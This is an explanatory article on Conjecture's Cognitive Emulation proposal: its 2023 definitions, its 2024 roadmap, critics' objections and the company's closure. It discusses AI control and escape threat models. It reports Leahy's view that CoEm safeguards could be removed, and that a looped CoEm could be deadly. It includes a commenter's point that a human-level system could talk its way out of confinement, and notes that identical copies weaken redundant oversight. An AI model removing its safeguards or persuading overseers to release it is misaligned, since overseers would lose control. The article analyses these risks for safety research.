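Conjecture hoped that careful users would apply CoEms to the hardest problems in alignment, where they could greatly speed up research on how to control superintelligence. It did not expect CoEms to make AI safe by themselves. CoEms might also advance epistemology, the study of how people gain knowledge, and so improve research methods in general. Conjecture hoped humanity could use the results to end the acute risk period before anyone deployed the first AGI. During this period, someone could build uncontrollable AI and nothing reliably prevents it.

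Conjecture acknowledged that its path to AGI was slower than the usual one, again using chess as an example. Deep Blue required a great deal of specialised human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero, which was in some ways simpler. A CoEm would also need careful human design, while Conjecture's competitors could simply train larger networks. Conjecture had said a week earlier that AGI might be less than five years away, so it would have little time to carry out its plan unless those competitors slowed down. Leahy told Greenberg that he was spending much of his time talking to policymakers, journalists and the public, partly because he thought slowing AI development was important and achievable.

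Conjecture also admitted that a malicious or careless user could still do terrible damage with a CoEm. The proposal was meant to get from "everything blows up always" to "it is possible to not blow things up". In the interview, Leahy compared early CoEms to a machine with a 200-page safety manual. He expected the safeguards to be straightforward to remove, and thought that removing them would often make the system more powerful. One way would be to run it in a loop, as the program AutoGPT did with GPT-4, so that it planned and acted towards a goal by itself. Leahy thought that a CoEm run this way and told to build nanotechnology could kill everyone. Its builders would therefore have to protect it as strongly as governments protect their secrets.

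Conjecture credited the ideas behind the proposal to others, naming Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability research, and Ought, a non-profit that worked on breaking reasoning into smaller steps. It also gave some credit to Christiano, the alignment researcher John Wentworth and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Conjecture saw its contribution as taking these ideas seriously and combining them. It withheld most of the technical details because other developers were racing to build powerful AI, so readers in February 2023 learned what a CoEm should be like but not how to build one.

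### Readable steps instead of one large model

The proposal became more concrete in July, with Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023). It defined a CoEm as a system that follows the reasoning processes people use to solve a task, and gave four things to avoid in building one:

- **Uncapped scaling.** Builders would not rely on the most intelligent model possible. They would create libraries of human-level "macros", reusable routines for particular tasks, and support them with smaller models trained for a purpose.
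- **Autonomous agents, alone or in swarms.** A larger system would build a suitable module for each human-level task, with a person involved throughout.
- **Big black boxes.** Builders would split human reasoning into explicit parts and give each part to the most specialised module that could handle it.
- **Unsupervised end-to-end optimisation.** Conjecture thought training was a good way for a network to learn about the world. It objected to letting training determine a system's entire behaviour, because the system's goals would then come from a process that nobody understands.

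Conjecture contrasted Cognitive Emulation with what it called the risky default path, in which a developer trains a superintelligent model, makes it as general as possible, builds agents on top of it and gives them open access to tools. It knew of no other AI architecture that both limited a system's capabilities and made it reason in ways people could understand. It also promised users guarantees about what a CoEm would do and why, and a chance to intervene. The main danger would then shift from AI pursuing its own goals to people misusing AI.

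Conjecture also used the introduction to pitch CoEms to businesses. People could read how a CoEm worked, change its method and correct its errors, whereas a user who got a wrong answer from GPT-4 might never know. Suppose, for example, that a law firm has a CoEm review a document in 20 visible steps, such as identifying the parties, checking the dates and comparing the payment terms. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and errors in different steps are independent, the whole review will be correct about 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰).

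Nearly one review in five would therefore contain a mistake. A lawyer can use the visible steps to find the one that failed and fix it without starting again, but the steps improve the success rate only if someone checks them. If the lawyer caught and corrected half the errors at every step, each step would be right 99.5 per cent of the time, and the whole review about 90 per cent of the time.

### The roadmap of December 2024

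Leahy and Alfour (2024) published the fullest plan for building CoEms, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, almost two years after the original post. They now presented AI as a software problem. They used "cognitive software" to mean programs for tasks that someone could describe on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern, but that programmers could not yet express in ordinary code.

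They argued that engineers normally have to understand a system before they can make it much more powerful. A traditional program that outgrows its programmers' understanding becomes so fragile that they can hardly add anything to it. Neural networks do not have this limit, because developers can make them more capable by adding data and computing power without understanding them any better. It is also harder to hold anyone responsible for what a neural network does. If a programmer at a social network wrote a line of code that made posts by an ethnic minority less visible, a court could find the line and the person who wrote it. A neural network could have the same effect without containing any such line.

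The roadmap had five phases, and Conjecture was already working on some of them in parallel. The first was a platform called Tactics, for writing and running small programs that combine ordinary code with requests to an LLM. Users could ask a model for a random fluffy mammal and store the answer in one line. Leahy and Alfour said that poor infrastructure had slowed their researchers more than any lack of ideas, so the platform also handled databases, logins and other routine tasks. On its product page, *Tactics*, Conjecture called the platform "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation" and promised that users could review every step. The first tutorials, published that December, showed how to make a simple text game and a copy of the web game Infinite Craft.

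Tactics applied part of the comparison with Rust by making each request to a model stand out from the surrounding code, so a reader could see where the Magic entered. But the models came from outside providers and were the kind of end-to-end system that Conjecture distrusted, and marking a request does not limit what the model can do.

The second phase was a new programming language, CTAC, short for Cognitive Tactics. Leahy and Alfour drew inspiration from Ltac, a language for writing proofs in the proof-checking program Coq. In Ltac, the single word "try" attempts a step and restores the earlier state of the proof if the step fails. They meant CTAC to make similar controls easy to add to programs that use AI. For example, a program might check a record of its recent actions and, if anything looked suspicious, pause until a person had reviewed it. They called the existing version an early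 proof of concept.

The third phase was to handle more tasks without making any single task harder. The model for this was Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 played the video game Minecraft by writing short programs rather than controlling the game directly. Later programs could reuse earlier ones, so Voyager gained abilities as code that people could read, while GPT-4 itself stayed the same. People could check this code before it ran, pause it while it was running, or study a record of what it had done.

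Leahy and Alfour warned that a similar system with free use of a computer's keyboard and mouse would be unsafe by default. Readable code can also become a mess. Voyager first wrote sensible programs for crafting a chest or mining coal, but later wrote "mineFiveCoalOresV2", which was too narrow to be of much use elsewhere. Thousands of programs like that would be hard to oversee even if a person could read each one. Leahy and Alfour thought the main problem of the third phase was preventing such a mess, and proposed better debugging tools, stricter programming languages and measures of complexity.

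The plan left skills that are difficult to express as code, such as writing in a certain style, to the fourth phase. Leahy and Alfour wanted a method of "deliberate teaching", in which developers would add one piece of knowledge to a model, check what it had learned, and undo the change if they had not intended the result. For instance, they did not want a model trained on programmers' comments to pick up human psychology as well. Existing models contain too much unknown material for this to work fully. The ideal starting point would be an "Empty Language Model", trained on patterns of language and reasoning but not on facts. Conjecture could not afford to build one, so it worked on adding knowledge to existing models more predictably. Leahy and Alfour reported significant progress but called the research highly speculative.

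Cognitive Emulation itself was the fifth and last phase. Mathematicians pass on their techniques for finding proofs mostly through conversation, and one major milestone would be to capture those techniques in a form that software could reuse. Experts would build these systems by teaching them, and would understand their own subjects better in the process. The whole plan assumed that humanity would choose not to go straight for superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour wrote that they had much more to say about what human cognition is and how to achieve it in software, but left that "for another day".

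## Objections to Cognitive Emulation, the replies, and how the project ended

Most people who objected to Cognitive Emulation shared Conjecture's fear of powerful AI. Some doubted that the company had a method at all. Others asked whether a human-like system would be safe, whether Conjecture could build one before its competitors built AGI, and whether human-level help would be enough to solve alignment.

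### A wish or a research plan

One commenter on LessWrong wrote that the proposal "sounds like a wish to me, not like a research agenda". The commenter argued that if anyone knew how to make human-like systems without Magic, little of the alignment problem would be left. Others found the idea appealing in the abstract and asked for one concrete line of research. One reader guessed that Conjecture would take language models apart and explain the pieces until little Magic remained. The one result of this kind that the reader had studied closely gave a clear match only for single-layer linear models, which are nothing like an LLM.

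Another commenter objected to Conjecture's expectation that a system of several parts would be easier to understand and redirect than one large network. This is not true of every such system, so designers have to show that it is true of their particular design. Leahy and Alfour later used Voyager's messy collection of Minecraft programs as an example of the problem.

On 9 March 2023, three readers who had spent a few hours discussing the post published a list of questions. They asked for examples of powerful systems that people could understand, and for an example of an experiment that would count as work on Cognitive Emulation. They thought the section on minimising Magic was the most important part of the post but explained too little for anyone to evaluate it. They also asked how many researchers Conjecture had and how many would work on the plan.

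Their hardest question was whether understanding a system is enough to predict what it will do after it has learned more. If neuroscientists fully understood a two-year-old's brain, they could say what the child can do now, but not necessarily what that brain would do at thirty. An AI that keeps learning poses the same difficulty. One of the three, Charlotte, argued that people and advanced AIs can both do almost anything in principle, given unlimited time. A useful forecast would have to include how quickly a system's errors will fall as it learns, and Charlotte expected this to be about as hard to predict for a readable system as for any other.

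Conjecture replied that it was collecting questions and planned to answer them in a new post within a couple of weeks. Its next detailed account was the introduction of July 2023, and the roadmap followed seventeen months later. The roadmap gave a partial answer about prediction, since people could check any ability a system gained as readable code. But a bounded system also needs a limit its builders can guarantee. According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a digest of Leahy's interviews and writing, the roadmap treated formal guarantees as a speculative, long-term possibility.

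A reader also asked why Conjecture would keep a method for controlling powerful AI to itself. Leahy gave a possible reason on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. He expected that someone could make a CoEm superhumanly intelligent just by "changing variables", after which it would no longer be safe. If he was right, publishing a working design would have helped the developers Conjecture wanted to slow down. Secrecy also meant outsiders could not tell whether a working design existed.

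In a February 2024 account of Conjecture's thinking, a former intern at the company described boundedness as a matter of degree. A system became more bounded each time its builders used a smaller model or moved some of its reasoning into steps a person could verify. In the short term, Conjecture wanted only to show that this was possible. The intern added that OpenAI and Anthropic were exploring related ideas, including process supervision, in which a model learns from feedback on each step of its reasoning as well as on its final answer. By this account, Conjecture did have a method, but it was less distinctive than the original post suggested.

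### Whether human-like systems are safe

Conjecture had claimed that people know a lot about building systems that are "broadly beneficial and safe" when everyone in them has human-level abilities. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, replied that people do not know how to do this, and that their ignorance was a major cause of the current danger. He argued that nobody had found a way to build corporations whose leaders would not race each other to develop AI. Even organisations founded for AI safety, he said, were racing and handing their results to companies such as Microsoft. He pointed out that Conjecture itself had cited the race as its reason for withholding technical details.

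Another commenter defended human institutions on their record. Food companies no longer routinely and knowingly put poison in food, and medicine seems to do more good than harm, both improvements on Victorian times. Conjecture was also making the fairly modest claim that people can usually keep the damage from human error within acceptable limits.

That is a reasonable description of food safety, where regulators have had many failures to learn from, but not of AGI development, where Conjecture thought one failure could be final. A laboratory staffed by CoEms could join the race just as one staffed by people can. Dai's objection is therefore strongest when applied to AGI development, the area that mattered most to Conjecture.

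Other readers doubted that human thinking is clear enough to copy. One, a chess player rated about 1400, said they looked only a few moves ahead, no further than they had as a beginner. Most of their skill came from an "entirely opaque intuition" about which moves and positions were good, developed through puzzles and many games. They could sometimes justify a move afterwards but could not explain the intuition well enough to teach it. AlphaZero, which Conjecture had used as an example of alien thinking, seemed to this reader to play in much the same way, with a trained network suggesting moves and a simple search checking them.

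If the player was right, a system that plays chess well for the same reasons humans do will contain a lot of Magic. Leahy accepted part of this when he said that LLMs would supply a CoEm's intuition. The design's safety then depends on whether the intuitive steps are small enough for someone to check each result.

Another commenter listed human weaknesses that a faithful copy might share. People are hard to interpret, hard to persuade, easily misled and often unethical, and more intelligent people are not reliably better in these ways. One reply was that builders need not copy the average person, and that if some people or groups are trustworthy and easy to understand, some CoEms could be too.

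A reader with a background in neuroscience added that engineers would have far more control over a CoEm than anyone has over a brain. They could read and edit every connection, wipe the system's memory, restore an earlier state and run the same test thousands of times. These advantages are real, but engineers have them with any neural network whose files they hold, including the end-to-end systems that Conjecture distrusted. A CoEm would be safer than those systems only if its builders also understood what the connections they read meant.

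Human ability is not a fixed limit either. People were bad at arithmetic until someone invented place-value notation, and then they became surprisingly good at it. A CoEm might discover a similar mental technique and become much more capable while still thinking like a person. The commenter who gave this example also noted that some people could probably talk a guard into letting them out of a locked room. A system with ordinary human skill at persuasion might do the same.

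### Speed and copies

Software, unlike a person, can be copied and sped up, and one commenter thought this left Conjecture with two bad choices. A single CoEm working at human speed would be little more useful than an employee. A thousand CoEms running a thousand times faster would be a completely different system with its own pressures and dynamics, and Conjecture would need a way to align it as a whole.

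The arithmetic supports the commenter's concern. In one calendar year, 1,000 copies running at 1,000 times human speed do a million person-years of thinking. That equals about 4.4 million years of work, because an employee might work 2,000 hours a year while a computer can run for all 8,760. No institution has experience of supervising a workforce like that, even if each copy is no cleverer than a capable person.

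Copies also weaken safeguards that depend on people being different from one another. Suppose a bank's two payment clerks each miss 5 per cent of fraudulent payments, and their mistakes are independent. If both check every payment, only 0.25 per cent of fraudulent payments (0.05 × 0.05) will get past them. If the bank replaces the clerks with two identical CoEms that each also miss 5 per cent, both may miss the same payments. In that case the second check adds nothing, and the bank lets through twenty times as much fraud as before.

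Conjecture's replacement test and its rule against swarms of autonomous agents both rule out such arrangements. These restrictions answer the safety objection, but CoEms would lose much of the speed that would make them useful, because one person could not follow the reasoning of Leahy's thousand helpers at full speed.

### Too slow to compete

One of the most sympathetic commenters thought systems of this kind were the best and fastest route to an AI safe enough to help with alignment, but expected the project to take 10 to 15 years. The commenter also thought mainstream machine learning would become catastrophically dangerous within about five years, and was frustrated that Conjecture had not mentioned any need to buy time. The commenter estimated that finishing in two or three years would take hundreds or thousands of people and at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that Conjecture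 had a handful of people and perhaps a few million dollars.

This estimate may be too long, because the commenter based it partly on the complexity of the brain's circuits, which Conjecture did not plan to copy. But even a much shorter project would have been hard to finish before AGI arrived, given how soon Conjecture itself thought that might happen.

One of the more pessimistic commenters thought a CoEm would be harder to build than any other AGI, because it resembled what researchers had tried before deep learning, and those attempts had worked badly until people turned to Magic. The commenter also expected only a short interval between the first AGI that could greatly help with alignment and the first very dangerous one. The commenter thought some other system would probably become that helpful before a CoEm did, and researchers could then use that system instead of waiting.

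Another reader would have liked the project much better if Conjecture had started it seven years earlier. Someone replied that the first attempt to sequence the human genome had been running for nearly seven years when a competitor began with a different technology, and the two finished at about the same time. The comparison supports the reply only if Cognitive Emulation was the faster technology, and Conjecture had said it was slower.

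The former intern gave a better reply, which was that Conjecture did not intend to win an open race. Most safety researchers try to keep the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making an AI safe, low because laboratories will not adopt a method that puts them far behind. Cognitive Emulation relied on governments to control how companies build advanced AI and to stop anyone from building a cheaper, unsafe kind. Under those rules, a safe system could be slow and expensive and still be the best one available.

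On this reading, Conjecture's public campaigning was essential to its technical plan. The intern had expected a research company and found that it did much more. Conjecture wanted to break what the intern called the "AGI orthodoxy", the assumption that ever larger black boxes are the natural future and that safety means adding precautions to them. It supported placing advanced AI development under a single international body. The intern cited the international prohibition on human cloning research and American control of nuclear research during the Second World War as evidence that governments can restrict a technology.

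A commenter on the intern's account thought this adversarial strategy was dangerous because Conjecture was more pessimistic than most of the field, probably including most safety researchers, and a small minority can do great damage by acting alone on a mistaken belief. The commenter wanted Conjecture to cooperate with the laboratories and test its pessimism with experiments. The intern worried that a company working in isolation would stop noticing its own errors.

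The intern's reply makes timing depend on politics rather than engineering. It assumes international controls that did not exist when Conjecture announced its closure. Without them, Conjecture had to compete in the market with a method it knew was slower.

### What human-level helpers could achieve

One reader struggled to see how using CoEms for alignment research differed from the familiar plan of building an aligned AI to align other AIs. Unlike an aligned AI, a CoEm needed known limits but not good values. However, using CoEms this way works only if a system can be useful enough for the research while remaining weak enough to be safe.

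Several commenters doubted that such a range exists. One argued that if a single human-level mind at human speed were enough to solve alignment, someone could already have solved it. More minds or faster ones would help, but they would bring back the dangers of copies and speed. Conjecture's expectations add to the doubt. According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, the company thought a CoEm might be worse than the best chatbots at some creative tasks but more reliable at following a constrained series of steps. Such reliable helpers would be valuable for running experiments and checking proofs. But if alignment still lacks a basic idea, they would be weakest at finding it, which is the most important part of the work.

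Leahy also had a use for CoEms that did not depend on solving alignment. He told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that he would use them to produce enormous economic value and trade it with everyone. He would get people whatever they wanted and tell them, "in return, don't build AGI". To keep the systems secure, Conjecture would join with one or more national governments and work closely with their militaries and intelligence services.

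A response published on LessWrong in April 2023 found this plan less attractive than the technical idea. It argued that Conjecture was presenting itself as "the good guys with the good AI", much as OpenAI and others had done, and questioned whether it was just "another horse entering the race". People outside would have to take the system's safety on trust, because they could not tell a locked-up CoEm from a locked-up black box. News of its success could also lead others to copy the design without its safeguards.

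The trading plan has a more basic problem. To pay everyone else not to build AGI, Conjecture would need systems that produced far more value than its competitors' systems, but it expected CoEms to take longer to develop. Governments would therefore have to hold the competitors back first, and governments that could do that would have much less need for Conjecture to pay anyone.

A commenter made a similar point about society as a whole, arguing that human-like minds would give every company and government more brainpower without changing their incentives. Some would use it for alignment research and others to build more powerful AI.

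### The end of the company

Conjecture also had to earn money while it worked on these problems. It released a transcription product called Verbalize in early 2023, according to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, and later offered its Tactics platform. It also trained its own language models. In February 2024, Leahy wrote that Conjecture had grown from "a chaotic group of 7" to a professional company of 20. The anonymous critics' staff count from the previous June suggests that it had stopped growing.

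Conjecture's *Our Story* compared the company to the Wright brothers, who concentrated on controlling an aircraft before giving it a powerful engine, while several competitors died testing machines they could not control. Language models were the engines, and Cognitive Emulation would be the aeroplane. Conjecture told customers that Cognitive Emulation would give them the predictable behaviour businesses wanted from AI. But the Wrights could test their controls on a glider with no engine, whereas a CoEm needed language models from the start. Conjecture's competitors could also use any improvement in the outside models behind Tactics.

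In 2025 Conjecture shifted from its research agenda towards a product. In March 2026 Leahy announced in a retrospective on his personal site that the company was ending. *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, which summarises the retrospective, links the change of direction to limited funding and commercial competition. Leahy argued that technology had advanced faster than the institutions needed to govern it, and that technical progress would not be enough without them. He still wanted technology to serve people, but chose to pursue that aim through policy and joined ControlAI.

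Conjecture failed as a business much as its anonymous critics had feared, because the founders still needed to make a profit even though they controlled the company. A shortage of money had already limited the work by December 2024, when the company could not afford the "Empty Language Model".

The closure is much weaker evidence against Cognitive Emulation itself. Conjecture never reached the last phase of its roadmap, so it never tested whether a complete CoEm would stay within its limits or whether its record of reasoning would be accurate. A company of about 20 people would probably not have finished such a project even if the idea was sound. The company's failure does support the commenters who thought the method could not compete without government help, and the former intern had said that the plan was never meant to work without that help.
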